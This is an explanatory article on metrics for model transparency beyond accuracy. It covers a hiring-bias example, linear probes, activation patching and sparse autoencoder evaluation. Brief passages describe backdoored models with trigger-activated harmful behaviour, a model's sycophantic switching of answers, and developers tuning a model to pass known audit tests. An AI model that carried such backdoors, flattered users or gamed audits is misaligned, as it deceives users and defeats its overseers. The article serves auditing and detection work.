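# Metrics for model transparency beyond accuracy: internal representations, training-data bias and chains of derived models

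## What does accuracy leave out?

In machine learning, a model's transparency is the extent to which people can find out how it works, what data shaped it and where it came from. People most often use accuracy as a stand-in for all of this. Accuracy is the share of test cases on which the model's answer matches the recorded answer, so a model that gets 850 cases right out of 1,000 has an accuracy of 85 per cent.

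Accuracy matters, since nobody should use a hiring model that is wrong half the time, however well its makers understand it. But it only counts right answers on one set of cases, and two models can get the same number right in very different ways. Understanding how this happens requires some knowledge of what a model is made of.

### Weights, activations and two rounds of training

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It uses a neural network, which is made of layers of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a stored number, called a weight, and adds up the results, usually replacing a negative total with zero. For example, a unit that receives 2 and 1 and has weights of 0.5 and −0.3 computes 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. A layer in a large model contains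 thousands of units, and the list of numbers they produce for a given input is that layer's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations are computed anew for every input.

A network's weights start out random, and software adjusts them during training. The software runs a passage through the network, looks up the probability *p* that the network gave to the word that comes next, and computes a penalty, usually −ln *p*. The penalty is 2.3 when *p* = 0.1 and 0.7 when *p* = 0.5. The software then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty and moves on to more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the result as a set of features learned from the data, which each layer combines into more abstract ones. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because the developer, who chose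 the data and the procedure, has no list of what the resulting weights stand for.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the developer trains a base model on an enormous and varied body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller body of data chosen for some purpose, such as radiology images or customer-service chats. It starts from the base model's weights instead of random ones, so the final weights are *W* = *W*₀ + Δ*W*, where *W*₀ is the base model's weights and Δ*W* is the change from fine-tuning. Anything from pretraining that fine-tuning does not undo remains in the final model. A company can download another company's base model and fine-tune it without ever seeing the text used to pretrain it.

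### Two hiring models with the same score

In this invented example, a logistics firm wants software to shortlist job applicants. Two vendors each offer a language model that reads an application and returns a score between 0 and 1, and the firm will shortlist anyone who scores above 0.5. To compare the models, the firm takes 1,000 old applications, 500 from the local ethnic majority and 500 from a minority. A panel that sees neither names nor addresses marks each applicant suitable or unsuitable, and finds 200 suitable people in each group.

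| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 850 | 850 |
| Suitable applicants rejected, of 400 | 75 | 75 |
| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted, of 600 | 75 | 75 |
| Majority applicants shortlisted, of 500 | 260 | 200 |
| Minority applicants shortlisted, of 500 | 140 | 200 |
| Suitable majority applicants rejected, of 200 | 5 | 38 |
| Suitable minority applicants rejected, of 200 | 70 | 37 |

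Both models are 85 per cent accurate. They also make the same number of mistakes in each direction, so their precision and recall are the same. Of the 400 people on each shortlist, 325 are suitable, and each model finds 325 of the 400 suitable people. A buyer who read only the first three rows would have no reason to prefer either model.

Model A's vendor fine-tuned it on ten years of the firm's own hiring decisions. During those years, managers turned down minority applicants more often than their applications warranted. The application form recorded postcode but not ethnicity, and most of the minority live in a handful of postcodes. Training adjusted the model's weights to lower the score for those postcodes because doing so helped reproduce the managers' decisions. Postcode became a proxy for ethnicity, meaning a measured quantity that stands in for an unmeasured one. If the firm had graded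 the models against its managers' old decisions instead of a fresh panel's, model A might well have scored higher than the others, because it was trained to reproduce those old decisions.

Model B treats the two groups alike on this test, but its vendor kept no record of which base model it used or who made it. The vendor downloaded the base model from a public website and fine-tuned it on a purchased set of CVs. The pretraining text may have included a leaked copy of the firm's old applications, in which case some of the 85 per cent accuracy comes from memorisation. The base model may also have behaviours that appear with warehouse jobs but never with office jobs. The firm would see the same 85 per cent whether or not either is true.

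Researchers call this situation model multiplicity. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) defines it as two models performing similarly on every metric in a chosen set but differing on some other metric. Whether two models fit this definition depends on which metrics are in the set. Models A and B are interchangeable if the set contains only accuracy, but not if it also includes a comparison between groups. Adding that comparison still doesn't reveal the gap in model B's history.

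### What else there is to measure

The hiring example contains three different objects of measurement, and they call for different tools.

One thing accuracy leaves out is what the model represents internally. An internal representation is the way a model's activations encode information about an input or a concept. Model A's activations may encode an applicant's ethnicity, inferred from postcode, school and surname, even though nobody entered it. Or the model may just apply a crude penalty to four postcodes. This matters to the firm because deleting the postcode field would remove the penalty, but a representation built from several clues could survive. Accuracy is 85 per cent either way, so the firm would have to examine the activations, or at least experiment with altered applications, to tell the difference.

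Another is the bias that the model took from its data. A common starting point is the demographic parity gap, which Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define as the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = | E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 0] |

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's output for applicant *x*, *a* is the applicant's group, and E denotes an average. If a place on the shortlist counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, model A's gap is |0.28 − 0.52| = 0.24 and model B's is |0.40 − 0.40| = 0. The panel found equally many suitable people in both groups, so a difference in suitability cannot explain model A's gap. But the gap measures only the model's decisions, so tracing it to the hiring records takes a further step, such as retraining the model without them and checking whether the gap shrinks. Some of the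 gap might have come from the base model.

Accuracy also leaves out what a model inherits from other models and passes on to them. Model B is a derived model (one made from another model), but its lineage, the record of which models it came from and in what order, is blank. Fine-tuning is one way to derive a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". A model can also affect other models while in use. If the firm sends model B's shortlist to a second model that ranks people for interview, the second model never receives a suitable applicant whom model B dropped, and testing the second model alone would not reveal the loss. Commercial products often contain several models. The report gives the example of ChatGPT, which combines models of different sizes with filters and web access.

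### Disclosure and measurement

People often confuse two senses of "transparency", disclosure and measurement. Disclosure covers what a developer publishes about a model, such as where the data came from, how much computing power the training took and what the model is for. Measurement covers what can be learned by testing the model itself. *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency* (Adkins, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2022) divides transparency more finely into documentation, reproducibility (whether outsiders can rebuild the system and get the same results) and interpretability (whether they can understand how it works). Documentation is a form of disclosure, interpretability belongs with measurement, and reproducibility needs some of each, because outsiders can rebuild only what the developer has described.

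A "transparency metric" can measure either what a company discloses or the model itself, which adds to the confusion. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 for how much they reveal about their data, models and distribution. A developer could earn full marks for describing a badly biased model candidly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term in a similar way. In *Measure*, part of its guidance on managing AI risk, NIST asks organisations for "transparency metrics" that assess whether the people concerned can get the information they need about a system. It lists testing the system as separate work.

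The hiring models show why disclosure and measurement cannot replace each other. Model A's vendor could truthfully publish the sentence "our model does not receive the applicant's ethnicity". Most readers would find that reassuring unless they also saw the measured gap of 0.24. Model B's measured gap is zero, but no number of further test applications will reveal the name of its base model, so somebody has to disclose it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds two practical objections to relying on publication alone: many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, and outsiders have good reason to doubt a company that checks its own work. It proposes an independent auditor with access to information the public cannot see. This answers both objections only if the auditor's measurements are sound.

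### When is a metric any good?

Validity is whether a metric measures what it is said to measure. Reliability is whether a repeated measurement, by the same analyst or another competent one, gives the same result. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which brought these ideas from the social sciences into the debate on algorithmic fairness, starts with the example of a person's height. Each ruler reading is the true height plus an error. Scatter in these errors is a problem of reliability, but if they scatter evenly around zero, averaging many readings gets closer to the true height. If the person always wears shoes, the readings may agree closely but all be too high, and this shared error in one direction is a problem of validity.

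Suppose an analyst asks model A to explain each of its 1,000 decisions in a sentence and counts how many explanations mention ethnicity. The count is zero, and it is zero again when she and a colleague each repeat the test. The result is perfectly reliable, but it is worthless as a measure of whether ethnicity affects the decisions, because ethnicity affects them through the postcode and the explanations never need to mention it by name.

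The opposite failure can occur with the parity gap when the sample is small. If two analysts each estimate model A's gap from ten applicants per group instead of 500, their estimates will be right on average, but the typical error (the standard error, √(0.52 × 0.48/10 + 0.28 × 0.72/10)) is about 0.21, nearly as large as the gap itself. One analyst could easily report a gap of 0.4 and the other no gap. With 500 applicants per group, the typical error falls to 0.03.

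More data fixes that sort of unreliability. Validity is harder to establish, because "bias" is an abstract concept that cannot be measured directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators tend to go straight from a vague concept to a test, and that they should first write down an explicit definition that others can dispute. The hiring example offers at least two definitions. One compares shortlisting rates, as the parity gap does. The other compares the share of suitable applicants rejected in each group, which for model A is 35 per cent of the minority and 2.5 per cent of the majority. Model A does badly on both measures, but the two can disagree. If the panel had found a smaller proportion of suitable people in one group than in the other, even a flawless model would have shown a parity gap while rejecting no suitable applicants. Jacobs and Wallach hold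 that disputes over such definitions are mostly disputes about values, expressed in mathematical terms. They also insist that validity is a matter of degree and must be supported by argument. Wallach and colleagues add that a metric valid enough for one use needs to be checked again before anyone applies it to another.

### What the auditor can see

An auditor's access to a model determines which of these measurements she can make. With black-box access she can only send the model inputs and observe its outputs, while white-box access also lets her inspect the weights and activations. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) include the ability to fine-tune the model in white-box access. They call the many arrangements in between grey-box access, such as seeing the model's output probabilities or some of its activations. Goyal and colleagues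 treat access as a series of steps, from the output to the raw score behind it and then back through the layers one at a time towards the input.

An auditor with only black-box access can still test the decisions that affect applicants. She can measure the parity gap if she knows which group each applicant belongs to. She can also submit the same application twice with different postcodes and see whether the score changes, which would do much to expose model A. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited.

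The argument for examining a model's internals is that an auditor can test only the inputs she thinks of. If she never varies the postcode, she will not discover whether the model relies on it. Casper and colleagues point out that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the model to pass them. It is an empirical question whether examining the internals reliably catches such cases, and the answer depends on the quality of the tools for reading activations.

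Even full access to a model's internals may not include its history. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues put data, documentation and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Limiting "white-box" to weights and activations distinguishes a request to inspect the model from a request for information about how it was made. An auditor with all of model B's weights could probe its activations but would still have to ask someone else what text its first maker had trained it on.

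## How can one test whether a model represents a given concept?

The usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts whether some property holds. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced the method on image-recognition networks, and other researchers later applied it to language models. In the hiring example, an auditor could use a probe to test whether model A's activations encode an applicant's ethnicity.

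### Building a probe

The auditor runs the 1,000 old applications through model A and saves one layer's activation for each, typically at the last word. She labels each activation with the applicant's group, 1 for the minority and 0 for the majority. Then she trains a classifier on 800 of the labelled activations, without changing model A's weights, and tests it on the remaining 200. She usually repeats this for several layers, because a property may be easy to read in the middle of a network but hard to read at the end.

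Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the general form of a linear probe:

*ŷ* = *g*(*W h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation, *W* and *b* are the probe's own weights, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. With only two groups, *W* shrinks to a single list of weights *w*, and the probe's estimate of the probability that the applicant belongs to the minority is

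*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, *h* = (2, 1), instead of the thousands in a real one, and training had produced *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −0.5. Then *w*·*h* + *b* = 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and *p* is 0.82. The vector *w* is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it each activation lies.

Many papers report a probe's AUROC instead of its accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

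### Has the probe just learned the task?

Suppose the auditor's probe gets 92 per cent of the 200 held-out applications right. The probe might have learned to infer ethnicity from other information in the activations, even if model A does not represent it. An activation may preserve nearly everything in the input, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough examples can then learn any task.

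Their remedy was to give the probe a second task that the model could not have learned. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each distinct word and attached it to every occurrence. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", that was the correct answer in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

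| Probe | Real task, % | Control task, % | Selectivity, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes were about equally accurate on the real task. On the control task, the large probe memorised nearly all the random labels, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Even the linear probe memorised many of the labels. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

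A control is useful only if it tests for the shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined whether its probes merely detected how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from. One of its controls shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B.

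The auditor can borrow this design. To test whether the probe relies on postcode, she shuffles the ethnicity labels among applicants who share a postcode and trains a control probe on the result. Each postcode keeps its mix of groups, so the control probe can still do well by recognising postcodes. If it gets 80 per cent right and the original gets 92, about 12 percentage points come from something else, perhaps surnames or schools. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is encoded in an activation from one that is merely computable from it, and this test doesn't show which applies to ethnicity. Model A might hold the surname and the school separately and never combine them, in which case the probe combined them itself.

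*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises the use of control tasks to evaluate probes. In its experiments, a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48 per cent on a control task with random labels, 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest among the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had ranked the same probe best. The paper argues that control tasks wrongly assume that accuracy on random labels must come from the probe alone.

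*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how complicated a probe has to be. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She uses a probe to compress them. A label to which the probe assigns probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.15 at *p* = 0.9. Bob needs the probe as well, so the total includes the bits used to send it. The message is short if the probe can use a simple rule and long if it has to memorise a list of words. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5 per cent on the real task and 91.9 per cent on the control, but the message was 85 kilobits long for the real task and 470 for the control.

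### Information that the model does not use

A selective probe shows at most that the model's representations contain information about the concept. The model may still make little or no use of that information.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. The answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time, and the base models did about that well. Some answered "1" almost regardless of the word. Yet linear probes on the activation at the end of the word recovered the count more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers, including for words the probes were not trained on and questions the model got wrong.

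In Qwen2.5-3B, some of the information was lost before the end of the prompt, where the model computes its answer. Probe accuracy there stayed below 80 per cent. Parts of the last two layers then widened the gap in probability between the wrong answer and the right one by about 21 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the models were given only a prompt. It still shows that a model does not necessarily act on information that a probe can read.

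One way to test for use is to delete the property and see what happens. Barez and colleagues give the formula for removing a probe's direction *w* from an activation:

*h̃* = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

For the two-number example above, *h*·*w* = 2 and ‖*w*‖² = 3.25, so *h̃* is about (1.08, 1.62), and *w*·*h̃* is zero. The probe gives every activation treated this way the same score. The analyst then lets the model continue from *h̃* and checks whether its output changes. If the output changes, the deleted information probably mattered, though the deletion may also have damaged something else. If the output stays the same, the model may have had a second copy of the information elsewhere, so the test cannot establish that the property is unused.

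### Activation patching

Activation patching is a more controlled test, because it replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One version takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the analyst gives the model the Colosseum prompt and saves its activations. The model favours "Rome".
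2. In the corrupted run, she gives it the Louvre prompt, and the model favours "Paris".
3. In the restored run, she gives it the Louvre prompt again but overwrites one activation with the saved one from the clean run. She then looks at how far the answer moves back towards "Rome".

The prompts share their language, grammar and subject, so a successful patch must involve whatever differs between the two landmarks. Deleting an activation would also disturb what the prompts share.

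To put a number on the movement, analysts often use the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a word before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the restored run. The normalised indirect effect is

(restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

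This one activation restored three quarters of the difference. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. Values can also fall outside that range, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes for a score of this kind. Datta and colleagues found a component in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B with a score of roughly −0.10 to −0.15, meaning that its clean activation made the answer worse.

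The normalised effect is easy to misread. If a patch broke the model and left it indifferent between Rome and Paris, the logit difference would be 0 and the normalised effect would be (0 + 2) / 6 = 0.33, which looks like a partial success. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They also warn against relying on probabilities, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

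The direction of patching also matters, because copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The first test misses components that the model needs together, since restoring one alone has no effect. The second misses components that can replace each other, since disrupting one has no effect. Real models contain backup components that take over when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that these backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so an important component could appear to have less than a third of its true effect. Patching results also apply only to the kind of prompts tested.

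Patching can also test a direction found by a probe or similar method, by swapping only the activation's component along that direction. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, had models label sentences such as "The welcome is warm" as literal or metaphoric. By patching whole activations, they found that those at the full stop after the sentence strongly influenced the label. They then searched the activations at that position for a small set of directions that would flip the label when replaced. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing 16 directions out of 4,096 flipped it about 79 per cent of the time. Because the search selected directions for their ability to flip the label, they might control only the choice between the two label words. But Li and colleagues could also use such directions to make the models' free-form explanations of adjectives more metaphorical, which is harder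 to explain if the directions control only that choice.

### Does the probe still work on new data?

Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data. An auditor needs probes to work on new cases, such as the applications that will arrive next year or a kind of deception that nobody has catalogued, and probes have had mixed results on such cases.

Researchers disagree most about whether models represent truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) presented evidence from probes and interventions that large models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction in their activation space. Other researchers found that truth probes could fail even on negated sentences, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task generally fail on others.

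*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of this on Llama 3.3 70B, using five types of true and false statements (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). It also used two sets of less ordinary lies. In the sycophantic set, the model first answered a science question on its own, correctly or not, then switched its answer when a user who claimed expertise asked the same question and preferred a different answer. In the other set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie because it broke the user's expectations.

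Every probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on data like its own training data, and the probes for the five ordinary types of lie worked well on one another's data. On the two unusual sets, those five probes scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them, so a general direction existed that the probes trained on narrower sets had missed. This is reassuring about the model but less so for an auditor, because she can train a probe only on the kinds of lie she already knows about.

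Ying and colleagues also tested whether the smaller Llama 3.1 8B used its truth directions. They pushed its activations along each direction and measured the change in its preference for correct over incorrect answers to factual questions. The directions specific to one type of truth mostly increased this preference slightly (+0.05 on average, in log-probability), but the general direction reduced it (−0.07). The test questions were all factual, which favoured the specific directions. Even so, the general direction was a poor indicator of what drove the answers, although it was the best at detecting falsehood across types of truth.

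Similar problems arose with a more ordinary property, the grade of a language learner's essay. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict these grades, using seven models and 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages. They measured how well the predictions agreed with the recorded grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and compared the probes with a simple program that used only essay length, sentence length and word length.

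| | Essays from the same collections | Essays from an unseen collection |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average agreement | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Lead over the simple program | 0.141 | 0.043 |

On an unseen collection, the probes lost about 35 per cent of their score and most of their advantage over counting words and letters. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suspect that the probes had relied on the topic, language or grading habits of each collection. A hiring probe trained on one firm's forms could go wrong in the same way.

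Some probes do transfer to new data. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes for grammatical correctness worked on other datasets and other kinds of error, though they were more accurate on the kind they had trained on (by 6.6 or 14 per cent on average, depending on the position in the sentence). More elaborate tools do not necessarily transfer better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), plain probes outperformed those built on sparse autoencoders when the data shifted. It seems that transfer has to be tested separately for each property.

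### What an auditor may claim

With a good probe and a sensible control, the auditor of model A could write: "On 200 held-out applications from this firm, a linear classifier recovered the applicant's recorded group from layer 12 in 92 per cent of cases, against 80 per cent for a control that could exploit postcode." Barez and colleagues consider it proper to use probing to show, as here, that sensitive information is present. They would want her to report how much the result varies across repeated training runs and data splits.

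To report that model A uses ethnicity to reject people, she would need evidence from an intervention. For example, she could patch the probe's direction between two applications that differ only in their clues to ethnicity and measure how much the hiring score changes. She also could not clear model B just because a probe on its activations had failed, since the information might be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

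A detector can be used to raise an alarm even if the auditor doesn't know what information the model uses. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a hidden harmful behaviour that is switched on by a trigger in the prompt. A simple linear detector, built without any examples of the trigger or the behaviour, identified the triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. Given what happened to the truth probes, though, the lack of an alarm is much weaker evidence that a prompt has no trigger than an alarm is that it has one.

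These tests require white-box access, or at least a developer willing to share activations and run patched versions of the model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) notes that the powerful models that raise the most concern are often proprietary.

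## Do the features found by sparse autoencoders show what a model has learned?

To build a probe, an auditor must already know which concept to look for. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to avoid this requirement. An analyst trains one on a model's activations without any labels, gets a list of tens of thousands of features, and then works out what each one stands for. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the hope that listing every feature in a model might let researchers check that it would never lie.

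### Why one neuron can respond to several concepts

Checking which inputs activate each neuron often fails to identify a network's concepts, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. The directions overlap, but this causes little interference if only a few of the concepts are present at once.

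Suppose a layer had only two neurons and represented three facts about job applicants: nursing experience as the direction (1, 0), a forklift licence as (0.6, 0.8) and fluent Spanish as (0, 1). The first neuron responds to both nursing and forklifts, so its value alone doesn't show which one is present. Even the whole activation can be ambiguous. For example, (1.2, 1.6) is 2 times the forklift direction, but also 1.2 times the nursing direction plus 1.6 times the Spanish one. A sparse autoencoder resolves such cases by favouring explanations that use few features, in this case the forklift licence alone.

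### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a list of feature strengths *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ, none of them negative and most of them zero. The decoder holds a direction *d*ⱼ for each feature and adds up the directions in proportion to the strengths:

*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Training leaves the language model alone. It adjusts the encoder, the directions and the constant *b* to reduce the average of

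‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes the strengths towards zero. The analyst sets λ to choose how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for sparsity. In the example, both readings reconstruct (1.2, 1.6) perfectly, but the strengths add up to 2 for the forklift reading and 2.8 for the other. The penalty therefore favours the forklift reading, even if the applicant is a Spanish-speaking nurse.

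Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps only the *k* largest feature strengths for each activation, and BatchTopK applies the same limit on average across a batch of activations. JumpReLU learns a cut-off for each feature, and Matryoshka arranges the features in a hierarchy. The list of feature strengths can be very long. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They turned each activation of 2,304 numbers into 73,728 feature strengths, of which about 160 were above zero in their main comparison.

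### Four ways to score the features

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a real language model represents, so researchers judge sparse autoencoders by indirect scores. The most common is explained variance, which measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect.

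Automated interpretability measures whether a feature has a describable meaning. One language model reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly and writes a short description. A second model uses only that description to predict which new passages activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5.

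Sparse probing starts from a concept that the analyst has labels for, such as the sentiment of a review. The analyst picks the feature that differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a probe on that feature alone and records the probe's accuracy. High accuracy suggests that a single feature represents the concept, instead of hundreds of features together.

The fourth score, causal editing, tests whether changing features changes the model's answers in the intended way. Given the statement "Paris is in France", the analyst replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and lets the model continue. If the edit succeeds, the model's answers place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

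These scores are fairly repeatable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored one sparse autoencoder five times with different random choices, and the interpretability, probing and editing scores typically varied by about 1 per cent or less. Their validity is harder to check. On artificial data with known features, Chanin found that probing scores tended to be higher for sparse autoencoders whose directions were closer to the true ones. But a version of the score that used 16 features was above 0.99 for almost all of them, even though their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check the interpretability and editing scores this way, because they need real text or a real model.

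### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial data to test whether an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four autoencoder designs on these activations and set each one to the correct number of features and the correct average number active, neither of which an auditor of a real model would know.

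The TopK sparse autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. BatchTopK came close to only 3 of the 3,200 true directions.

In a more realistic version, the most common features could appear in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. Common features account for most of the variance, so a sparse autoencoder can score well without recovering the rare ones. This is a problem for an auditor looking for a rare behaviour, such as one that model B might show only for warehouse jobs.

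The artificial features occurred independently, whereas real concepts tend to occur in groups. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this made their test easier than the real problem. They also ran the four designs on a more structured artificial dataset, where TopK again came closest to the true features and the others did much worse.

### Good scores from partly random features

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well sparse autoencoders would score on a real model if they were prevented from learning properly. They built three versions. The first had random feature directions that stayed fixed during training. In the second, the directions could move, but their cosine similarity to their random starting points had to stay at 0.8 or more (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The third had a fixed random encoder, so chance determined which inputs activated each feature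 most strongly. The table gives the results for BatchTopK on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| | Fully trained | Fixed directions | Nearly fixed directions | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The best handicapped version scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the handicapped versions match the trained ones and that the usual scores are not enough to establish that a sparse autoencoder has found meaningful features.

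"Match" slightly overstates the result, because the comparison takes the best handicapped version for each score. The 0.69 on probing and the 0.73 on editing come from different versions, and no single version did about as well as the fully trained one on every score. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training does improve the features, but often by so little that readers can learn hardly anything about them from a score of 0.72 alone.

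The "nearly fixed" directions may not be very random, because they can still move towards real concepts. This freedom explains some of the result but probably not most of it. A direction that starts out perpendicular to a concept can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it while staying within the 0.8 limit (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which may be enough to do well on a test. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31. The probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. They suggest that chance is enough to explain the probing result, since a few of the tens of thousands of features will line up with almost any concept.

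### Features from a model that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on language models that had learned nothing. They took models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models, and replaced their weights with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders as usual on the models' activations. In many settings, the interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those for the trained models, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and interpretability fell to about chance.

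A random network can produce interpretable features because the word "forklift" enters it as the same list of numbers each time, and the network passes much of that pattern on. A feature that responds to "forklift" is easy to describe and scores well, but it reflects the text rather than training. If the auditor finds such a feature in model A, she has not yet learned anything specific to that model.

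Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the two kinds of model. For each feature, they worked out what share π(*v*) of its activation fell on each distinct word or word fragment *v* and computed the entropy:

*H* = −Σ π(*v*) ln π(*v*)

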